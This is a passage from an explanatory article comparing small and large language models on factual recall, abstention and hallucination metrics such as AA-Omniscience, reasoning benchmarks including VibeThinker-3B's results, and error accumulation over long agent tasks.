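One was the scoring. In the first version, a wrong answer counted as −1, and Li stated that a tier's score could fall below zero. But the released code raised every negative tier score to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters scored about 5% with these floors and −39% without them, whereas models with more than 500 billion scored 57% with them and 51% without. The floors shrank the measured gap between the two groups from 90 points to 52.

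The other problem was that some questions were flawed. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in and accepts only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Another gives Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, so "databases" is marked wrong, even though his best-known work is in databases.

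| | First version | Benjamin and Lawrence's reanalysis | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for a wrong answer | −1, but no tier below 0 | −1, no floors | 0 |
| Questions | 1,400 | 1,269 | 1,311 |
| Open-weight models in the fit | 89 | 89 | 93 |
| R² | 0.917 | 0.815 without floors | 0.910 |
| R² for MoE models, total and active parameters | 0.79 and 0.51 | Total still predicts better | 0.67 and 0.41 |
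| Points gained per month at fixed size | −0.10 | Between −0.4 and +0.4 | +0.13 |
| Estimated size of GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

Three findings held up in every check that Benjamin and Lawrence made: recall rises with the logarithm of model size, total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do, and recall at a fixed size hasn't improved over time. The size estimates for closed models did not hold up, and the revised 90% range for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, is too wide to be of much use.

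In the revised version, Li removed 89 questions and stopped penalising wrong answers, so scores can't be negative and the floors no longer matter. Some doubtful questions may remain. The revised paper still lists Suciu as a highly cited researcher whom few models recognise, but an error in the answer key could explain that result.

Dropping the penalty also makes accuracy depend on both what a model knows and how willing it is to answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that declines. In the revised version, Claude Opus 4.5 scores as if it had about 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 as if it had 236 billion. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

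### Converting between accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) originally contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates wrong answers from questions the tested model declined to answer.

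The test's three metrics are linked. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both in per cent, then a share H of the remaining 100 − A questions got wrong answers, so

net score = A − H × (100 − A)/100.

For example, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% in the 2025 results, so its net score was 16 − 0.26 × 84, or about −6. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so its net score was 39 − 0.81 × 61, or about −10. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly but had the lower net score, because it gave wrong answers to most of the others instead of declining to answer.

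The conversion also works in reverse, from net score to hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy on the current version of the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means it answered 12% of all questions wrong. Since it didn't answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. A high rate matters less when a model has few questions left to get wrong, so wrong answers as a share of all questions are a better measure of how often it will mislead a user.

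The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. More generally, if a wrong answer costs c times what a right one gains, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

c / (1 + c).

On AA-Omniscience, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. For a medical question where a mistake does nine times as much harm, the threshold would be 90%. A user with a different c can recalculate the score as A − c × (percentage wrong), which may change which model scores highest.

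Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, enough to rank fourth out of the 36 they tested. They also found that accuracy clearly rises with model size, but the hallucination rate doesn't consistently fall. A small model's good net score may therefore reflect caution more than knowledge.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy, so most scores fell and can't be compared with older results. About a tenth of the original questions are public. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by an average of 0.2 points, which suggests that few models had gained much from training on the public ones.

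The older version still offers a useful comparison within one family. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B the same score on the company's composite index as GPT-5 at its medium setting. But on AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.5 27B had a net score of −42, compared with −30 for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and −10 for GPT-5.

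### Training a model to abstain

A maker can cut a model's wrong answers without teaching it many new facts. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, Inkling Small, on version 1.1. (Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion total parameters.)

| | Inkling Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 77% | 53% |
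| Accuracy | 32% | 34% |
| Hallucination rate | 61% | 27% |
| Net score | −9 | 16 |

If only the hallucination rate had changed, the net score would have risen to 32 − 0.27 × 68, or about 14, so abstention accounts for nearly all of the 25-point improvement. Abstaining more often doesn't seem to have reduced the number of correct answers. If Inkling Small had declined questions at random until it attempted only 53%, its accuracy would have fallen to about 22%. Inkling 2 Small instead answered slightly more questions correctly, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

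This comparison shows that the hallucination rate can fall by more than half while accuracy barely changes. It isn't a controlled experiment, though, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

Very small models can abstain too. In Artificial Analysis' results for version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, behind two Gemini 4 models at 4%. It therefore answered at most 8% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. A model can achieve a low rate by answering very little, so LFM3-1.7B isn't necessarily the more useful source of facts. It could still suit a system that passes unanswered questions to a search engine or a larger model, where a wrong answer is worse than none.

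### Small models that beat a larger one

Late in 2026, two small models outscored a larger one on AA-Omniscience in both accuracy and net score. Artificial Analysis reports these scores in *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026), and the percentage of wrong answers can be calculated from them.

| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
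|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion | 23% | 25% | 33% | −2 |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 4.2 billion | 19% | 22% | 27% | −3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 17% | 23% | 29% | −6 |

MiniCPM5-15B's lead over Qwen3.8 27B comes only partly from answering more questions. MiniCPM answered about 48% of the questions and Qwen about 40%. Qwen was right on roughly two in five of the questions it answered, so answering another 8% of the questions at the same rate of success would have raised its accuracy by about 3 points, or half of MiniCPM's lead. The true effect is probably smaller, since a model is usually less accurate on questions it would otherwise decline. Nanbeige4.3-3B answered about as many questions as Qwen, so guessing more often can't explain its lead.

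Chance could explain Nanbeige's 2-point lead but not MiniCPM's result. With 6,000 questions, the unpaired 95% margin on the difference between two such accuracies is about 1.4 points, and it would be somewhat wider if version 1.1 has many fewer questions. Nanbeige's lead is only just outside that margin, and rounding could have inflated it.

Li's results suggest that exceptions like these should occur occasionally. In the revised version, the 90% range for a model's size, estimated from its score, runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. This is equivalent to about 8 points either side of the fitted line. For the difference between two models with independent errors, the range is about 11 points either side, which is the effect of a fivefold difference in size. Qwen3.8 27B is less than twice the size of MiniCPM5-15B, so MiniCPM's lead is unremarkable.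 Nanbeige4.3-3B's result is more surprising because Qwen is 6.5 times its size, but people notice the most striking exceptions out of many possible pairs. This calculation assumes that scores on AA-Omniscience scatter about as much as those on Li's test.

Training data may explain much of the scatter. Parameter count limits how much a model can store, but its maker chooses what to train it on. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text, marking the useful passages reduced the loss of knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, with no change in model size. A 27-billion-parameter model trained mostly on code and mathematics could easily recall fewer facts than a smaller one trained on more reference works.

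Some evidence suggests that Qwen is the unusual model here. Li found a cluster of small Qwen models that scored like models only 0.3 to 0.4 times their size. If Qwen3.8 27B is similar, it probably knows about as much as a typical model with 8 to 11 billion parameters. Its loss to MiniCPM5-15B would then be unsurprising, and its loss to Nanbeige4.3-3B would be much less surprising. This is only a guess about Qwen3.8 27B, but it is a reason to compare a new small model with several larger ones before concluding that it knows a lot for its size.

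The test may also be too hard to separate these models well. All three answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, and version 1.1 removed the easier ones. Qwen3.8 27B might do better than the other two on moderately rare facts, such as those in Li's third tier.

The size rule therefore works well only when models differ greatly in size. A 4-billion-parameter model is unlikely to recall more facts than a typical 400-billion-parameter one. When two models differ in size by less than a factor of about five, a direct test is a much better guide than their parameter counts.

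### Whether reasoning helps a model recall facts

A reasoning mode often helps a model recall a single fact, even though this doesn't seem to require any reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 simpler ones about people, places and works, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question to see whether the model could ever answer correctly. Reasoning helped in every case, and with many samples it nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA questions that Qwen3-32B could answer.

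Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Too much filler reduced the benefit, and no amount of it matched real reasoning across many samples.

Recalling related facts also helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly but got the answer after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning turned off, which recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

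The same process can lead a model to a wrong answer if the model invents facts along the way. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains some of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more from reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models, and the conclusion is based on relative gains, which look larger when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 10% to 15% is a 50% gain, while a rise from 40% to 45% is a gain of only 12.5%.

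Reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, which limits how far it can close the gap between small and large models. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it hadn't stored. Frontier models such as GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall. The smallest Gemma 3 model had stored only 15%, which left far fewer for reasoning to recover.

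In Li's revised results, reasoning raised the score in 18 of 30 pairs of the same model with and without it. The average change across all 30 pairs was +2.3 points, with individual changes ranging from −11.0 to +17.3. The fitted line predicts roughly the same gain from making a model 1.4 times larger. It predicts a gap of about 32 points between a 4-billion-parameter model and a 400-billion-parameter one.

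Developers could probably use reasoning to improve factual recall further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models recall facts less well than they could. Telling them to think step by step helped on factual questions, although they don't need the instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall.

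Reasoning can also make a model more likely to guess. When Benjamin and Lawrence removed the score floors from Li's first version, turning on reasoning lowered the penalised scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Hunyuan A13B by 8 to 14 points. These models declined fewer questions and gave more confident wrong answers. Anyone who turns on reasoning to improve recall should therefore count wrong answers as well as right ones.

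## Measuring the gap on reasoning problems with checkable answers

By 2026, a 3-billion-parameter model could solve most AIME problems. For several years, many researchers had believed that only very large models could reason in several steps. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) traces this belief to early studies that found the ability only in models with more than about 100 billion parameters.

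### How small models learned to reason

Distillation did much to change this view. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports that small models fine-tuned on solutions written by a large one did better with several different solutions to each problem than with one. The cost of generating solutions rises in proportion to their number, but the developer pays it only once, while a larger student model costs more every time someone uses it.

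According to *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), a model with only 125 million parameters scored 63.1% on grade-school mathematics after training on TinyGSM, a set of 12.3 million problems generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. DeepSeek later distilled its 671-billion-parameter R1 model into models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning seems to work less well for small models without first distilling a larger model into them. *Scale or Reason?* cites a DeepSeek experiment in which a distilled model averaged 71.6 across several benchmarks, while its counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. In a similar Mistral experiment with a 24-billion-parameter model, the difference was only about 2 points.

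Distillation can also fail. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports an attempt to distil the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B-Preview into Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The students wrote much longer and more sophisticated reasoning but scored lower on MATH and AIME 2024 than the tuned models they started from, which suggests that a small model can learn the style of a larger one's reasoning without its accuracy.

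### A survey of 72 small models

Srivastava and colleagues tested 72 models from six families, most with up to about 30 billion parameters, plus compressed versions of larger ones. Eight of the 14 tests were familiar benchmarks of mathematics, science and common sense. In the other six, the model had to sort 8, 16 or 32 random numbers. They ran the tests three times. Small models often give a correct answer in the wrong format, so they used GPT-4 models to mark many of the answers. On 100 easy science questions, human markers accepted 75 answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, but a program looking for fixed patterns accepted only 8.

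| Model | GSM8K | Average on the sorting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 97.3 |

Between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the Qwen2.5 models gained 11 points on GSM8K and 47 on sorting. GSM8K scores were close to the maximum, which hid most of the difference. Sorting requires almost no factual knowledge, and models can't memorise the answers to random lists, so the large gain is good evidence that reasoning depended on size in these models. However, the models had to give the sorted list directly, and a current model that writes out its steps would probably do better.

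The larger models also did better on two harder variants of GSM8K. On MR-GSM8K, which tests reasoning about the intermediate steps of a solution, Qwen2.5 3B scored 11.0 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 55.6. On GSM-Plus, which alters the original problems, the smaller model lost 16.4 points and the larger one lost 12.7.

Training also mattered a great deal. Qwen2.5 7B scored 37 points higher on GSM8K than Mistral 7B, a model of nearly the same size. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Qwen2.5's pre-training on 18 trillion tokens of text and its later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

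The effects of compression varied greatly by method. Storing Llama 3.1 70B with 8 bits per parameter lowered its scores on GSM8K and sorting by less than half a point each. With 4 bits, Qwen2.5 14B scored no lower on GSM8K but dropped 5 points on sorting, so damage from quantization can also go undetected on an easy test. The 4-bit model still sorted much better than the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model.

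Pruning did far more harm. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.5 to 51.9 on GSM8K, from 60.1 to 15.9 on sorting and from 24.2 to 0 on MR-GSM8K. The survey also reports poor results for distillation used to repair pruned models. Developers usually repaired them with GSM8K problems, and the repaired models often wrote nonsense on other tests. These results don't contradict the gains from distilling reasoning into an intact model.

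### The training of VibeThinker-3B

In the first stage of training VibeThinker-3B, released in June 2026, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on solutions by larger models, aiming for variety as well as accuracy. They rewrote reliable problems into new ones, treated the larger models' most common answer to each as correct, and kept several valid solutions instead of one.

For each subject, they also picked the saved copy of the model with the highest pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. They then merged the parameters of the chosen copies into one model. They used pass@K because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it has a 1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, which gives the training a success to reward.

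The reinforcement learning weight given earlier, w = exp(−γ · D), is highest for problems that the model solves half the time. The distance from one half is

D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)),

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. If γ is 1, a problem solved 90% of the time has a weight of about 0.69. The weight multiplies each answer's "advantage", which measures how much better or worse its reward is than the group's average.

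The team let the model write up to 64,000 tokens throughout this stage. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, they had started the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor on a short limit and raised it gradually. The same approach damaged the 3-billion-parameter model's long reasoning, and raising the limit later didn't fully repair it.

Once the model was accurate at mathematics, the team encouraged shorter solutions by moving some reward from long correct answers to short ones. For example, if a group contains two correct answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong answers still get 0, however short they are.

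The team added self-distillation because training on one subject after another can erase earlier skills. To choose the most useful of the model's own solutions, Xu and colleagues calculated

S = −(1/T) Σ ln P(token),

where T is the number of tokens in the solution and P is the probability that the model being trained gives each token. A low S means that the model would probably have written something similar anyway, so it has little to learn from the solution. A very high S may indicate an error or odd formatting. The team mostly used solutions from the middle and upper part of the range.

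The total effect of such training can be very large. The 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor's score on AIME 2025 rose from 4.3% before post-training to 74.4% after it, at a computing cost of $7,800, excluding the original pre-training. It is much harder to tell which stages mattered. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the technical report on the 3-billion-parameter model doesn't include controlled experiments for every stage or disclose the total cost.

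### VibeThinker-3B against larger models

The table compares VibeThinker-3B with a 4-billion-parameter model and three of the largest open-weight models in the report by Xu and colleagues. HMMT is a student mathematics tournament, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OJBench consists of competition programming problems. The larger models' scores come from other sources, so small differences mean little.

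| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | GLM-5 (744B) | Kimi K2.5 (1T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 93.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 87.6 |

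VibeThinker-3B comes close to DeepSeek V3.2 on the first four tests with less than a two-hundredth of the parameters. It leads Qwen3.5-4B by 10 to 28 points on the mathematics tests and by 15 to 18 on the programming tests. Whatever the exact ranking, these results show that 3 billion parameters are enough for a high level of competition mathematics.

But the gap reappears on harder problems. VibeThinker-3B scores within 2 points of GLM-5 on AIME 2026 but nearly 9 points behind it on HMMT 2025, where it makes five times as many errors. On OJBench, it trails GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 by about 16 points. Someone who looked only at AIME could wrongly conclude that size no longer matters for reasoning.

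Like VibeThinker-3B, Qwen3.6-27B is a small model that has caught up with a much larger one. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that Qwen3.6-27B beat a predecessor 15 times its size on all the coding benchmarks in a comparison. The smaller model was also newer, so the result partly reflects progress in training.

### Claim-level voting over 32 attempts

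Xu and colleagues also report higher scores for a method that they call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem and extracts five important claims from each. It then tries to confirm or refute every claim. An attempt's weight is

r = (share of its claims that pass)^5.

An attempt whose five claims all pass has a weight of 1. One failed claim lowers the weight to 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and two lower it to about 0.08. The method adds the weights of the attempts that reached the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. One attempt with no failed claims therefore narrowly outweighs three attempts with one failed claim each.

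| Test | Single attempt | With voting | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 5.3 | 62% |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 2.8 | 49% |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 6.1 | 57% |
| BruMO 2025 (Brown University Math Olympiad) | 93.8 | 99.2 | 5.4 | 87% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 4.2 | 18% |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 9% |

Voting removed about half or more of the errors on the four easier mathematics tests but less than a tenth on GPQA Diamond. Missing knowledge could explain the small gain on GPQA Diamond, since a model that gets a chemical property wrong will probably do so in most of its 32 attempts. Problems that are too hard for the model can evidently also limit the gain, because voting removed less than a fifth of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, where few failures should come from missing facts.

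These results don't fairly measure the gap with larger models. Even before the checking step, 32 attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one attempt of the same length by a dense 96-billion-parameter model. The larger models could use voting too. Raschka would keep scores with voting separate from ordinary ones, which seems right. The team doesn't report how a simple majority vote over the same attempts would score, so the benefit of checking individual claims remains unknown.

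### Does reasoning fit into few parameters?

Xu and colleagues propose in their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis that reasoning fits into a compact core because a model can reuse a few procedures, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, across a huge number of problems. Knowledge, they argue, can't be compressed this way because it consists of many separate facts and concepts.

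*The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this distinction. If known rules turn each independent fact into answers to c different questions, a model that stores M facts can answer c × M questions. For example, a model that stores someone's birth year and can subtract doesn't need to store the person's age in every later year. Reasoning reduces the number of facts to store, but memory still limits how many independent facts the model can hold. The argument doesn't cover how many parameters the rules themselves need, which is the main question about small reasoning models.

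The team's main evidence for the knowledge half of the hypothesis is the shortfall on GPQA Diamond. But this test mixes knowledge with reasoning, and scores on it don't match model size very closely. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by 6 points with only slightly more parameters. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scores 81.9%, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2.

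The 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker model scored 46.7% on GPQA Diamond, and its successor, with twice the parameters, scored 23.5 points higher. On Li's recall test, doubling a model's size adds only about 5 points. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but most of the gain probably came from better training, including the new reinforcement learning stage for science. The team's paper on the earlier model suggested that small models may be inherently limited in general knowledge, but also that better methods could close the gap, and the later gain fits the second suggestion better.

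The reasoning half of the hypothesis has problems too. OJBench's hard programming problems need little factual knowledge and have answers that a program can check, yet VibeThinker-3B's score is 71% of Kimi K2.5's. On GPQA Diamond, the test that supposedly exposes the small model's lack of knowledge, the figure is 72% after correcting for guessing. By this measure, the small model falls about as far short on both tests. Its base model came from a family specialised in code, so a lack of exposure to programming doesn't obviously explain its OJBench score.

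The objection that small models learned from larger teachers is weaker. The hypothesis is about how many parameters a model needs to store a reasoning ability, and a model that learned the ability from a teacher still has to store it.

Some evidence also suggests that the ability is narrow. On the Hugging Face page of WeiboAI, which publishes the model, a user reported testing it on 80 small logic-grid puzzles. VibeThinker-3B solved 54 on its first try. With retries for badly formatted answers, and counting three remaining format failures as correct, it reached 85%, about the same as a quantized Qwen3.5-4B. The test was informal, and its strict answer format probably lowered the model's score. Still, the puzzles require hardly any factual knowledge, so a general reasoning core should have given VibeThinker-3B a clear lead, like the one it had on competition mathematics.

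Another user complained about the model's code for linear algebra routines. WeiboAI replied that the release focuses on competition programming and other checkable tasks, not on tool use or broader real-world coding. The model card also recommends the model for mathematics, programming and science problems with checkable answers, and says its training did not cover tool calls or work as a programming agent.

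Xu and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, that a small model can reach the top level on many well-defined problems with checkable answers. They accept that a 3-billion-parameter model trails leading models on broad knowledge, and they don't claim that it matches them in general ability. The scores support their claim for competitions at about the level of AIME, but provide much less support for the idea of a compact core that would work equally well on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning.

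### What happens when every size gets the same training

Xu and colleagues didn't apply their final recipe to a larger model, so their results can't show how much size matters when training is equal. *Scale or Reason?* comes closer to measuring this. It uses one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to answer the same prompts with reasoning mode on and off, then fine-tunes Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the reasoning or the direct answers.

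The first three score columns below are averages for open-ended mathematics tests after training on general prompts. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used only mathematics prompts. It shows how much worse models trained on reasoning did on open-ended general tasks than models trained on direct answers.

| Student size | Direct answers | Reasoning | Gain | Loss on general tasks after mathematics-only training |
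|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 4.7 | 23.6 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 6.1 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 21.1 | 1.6 |

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning narrowly beat a 14-billion-parameter one trained on direct answers, so better training can make up for a nearly fivefold difference in size. But training both models on reasoning instead of direct answers widened the larger one's lead from 14 points to 19.

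This suggests VibeThinker-3B caught up partly because its makers trained it unusually intensively for its size. The experiment used only one pass through the data and no reinforcement learning, so longer training might narrow the gap again, especially on tests where large models already score close to the maximum. It also included no models larger than 14 billion parameters.

The losses in the last column may help explain why some small reasoning models are uneven. Training on mathematical reasoning badly hurt the smallest models' general abilities but barely affected the largest model. VibeThinker-3B seems to have avoided part of this loss, since it scored 93.4% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Its training included general conversation and a final stage devoted to instructions.

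In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, the first version of the same study, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning becomes more valuable as models grow. The revised version adds that, at equal computation, training on reasoning helped only models of about 7 billion parameters or more, and only on open-ended tasks. One reason is that wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, so small models, which are wrong more often, use more of their computation on wrong answers.

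*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) found that parameter count didn't predict how well language models solved Japanese riddles, although newer models did better. This seems to contradict the link between size and reasoning, but the riddles were very hard for nearly all the models, which makes a difference between sizes difficult to detect. Average accuracy was about 9% for models without reasoning and 19% for those with it.

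### Chaining problems that a model can solve separately

Another way to look for differences that ordinary tests miss is to join two problems so that the second uses the answer to the first. Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, and X is the total number of rolls. If X children each need 3 pencils, how many pencils do they need? The model has to work out that X is 24 before it can calculate the answer, 72.

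A model that solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. If a large model solves 95% of the individual problems and a small one 85%, their expected scores on pairs are about 90% and 72%. The gap grows from 10 points to 18 even if chaining adds no difficulty. The tester should therefore compare each model's score on pairs with its own expected score. If the small model solved only 60% of the pairs, difficulty with chaining would account for about 12 points of its shortfall.

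*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) applied this test to pairs of GSM8K problems. Most models scored below their expected level, and the shortfall was larger for smaller models and those specialised in mathematics. The study attributes the shortfall to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second problem, not to leaked test questions. *Scheherazade* (2024) extended the method to longer chains. Some chains can be solved in the order the problems appear, while others require information from a later problem first. Random if-then branches prevent a model from memorising the sequence.

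*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that three newer models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters still had trouble combining facts they knew. It tested them on 20 questions that each required linking two facts. The models answered nearly all the questions about individual facts correctly, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The experiment included no larger models, so it can't show whether size would help.

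*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that size alone may not prevent reasoning failures. It split mathematics problems into intermediate steps and tested models on each step separately, then on the whole problem, with and without an outline and the answers to the steps. In 33–48% of cases, a model solved every step but failed the whole problem even with the outline and answers. This was the most common type of failure for every model, from gpt-oss-20b to the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

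The 2024 finding that chaining problems together lowers accuracy more for small models may therefore not hold for current ones. VibeThinker-3B would be a good model to test because it is small and specialised in mathematics, but Xu and colleagues report no results on chained problems. A tester could build pairs from problems that both the small and the large model usually solve, so that errors would come mostly from the chaining and not from the individual problems.

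## How the gap changes on long, many-step tasks

An AI agent that fixes a bug or prepares a report may take hundreds of steps, such as opening a file, running a command or reading the result. Over that many steps, a small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference in the share of tasks completed. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. A model that is 99% reliable per step would complete 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that is 99.5% reliable would complete 61%.

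Solving p^t = s for t gives the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the task can be 69 steps long, at 99.5% about 138, and at 99.9% about 693. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle. Short tests are poor at detecting such differences. An unpaired comparison needs about 2,300 questions before a gap between 99% and 99.5% exceeds the 95% margin of error.

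The formula often fails for real agents, because their errors can cluster and the agents can sometimes correct them. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong on average, but all its errors fall in a tenth of its tasks, where it gets 10% of steps wrong. It then completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, not the 37% the formula predicts.

Suppose a small model gets 2% of steps wrong but notices and repairs four out of five of those errors. That leaves 0.4% of steps wrong, so it completes 67% of 100-step tasks. A larger model that gets only 1% of steps wrong but never repairs anything completes 37%. This kind of recovery is easier in programming, where a failed test shows the agent that something is wrong, than in work such as emailing customers, where a message sent to the wrong person is harder to undo.

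### A long task without knowledge or planning

Larger models might do better on long tasks because they know more or plan better. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If the first two words named are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−7), the correct answers are 12 and then 5. The model can look up every number in the list and is told which word to add at each turn.

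With reasoning turned off, all the Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion) tested were almost perfect on the first turn, except the two 4-billion-parameter models. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have averaged less than about 95.5% per turn, so it got worse as the task went on.

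Larger models lasted more turns in both families, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. This is good evidence that size improves reliability as well as knowledge, although each family had only three or four sizes. The trend held when the models wrote out their steps.

Repeated sampling didn't make Gemma 3 12B as reliable as a larger model. Sinha and colleagues had it answer each turn many times and took the most common answer, using as many tokens as it would have used to write out its steps. This helped only slightly.

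### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could fall over time because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

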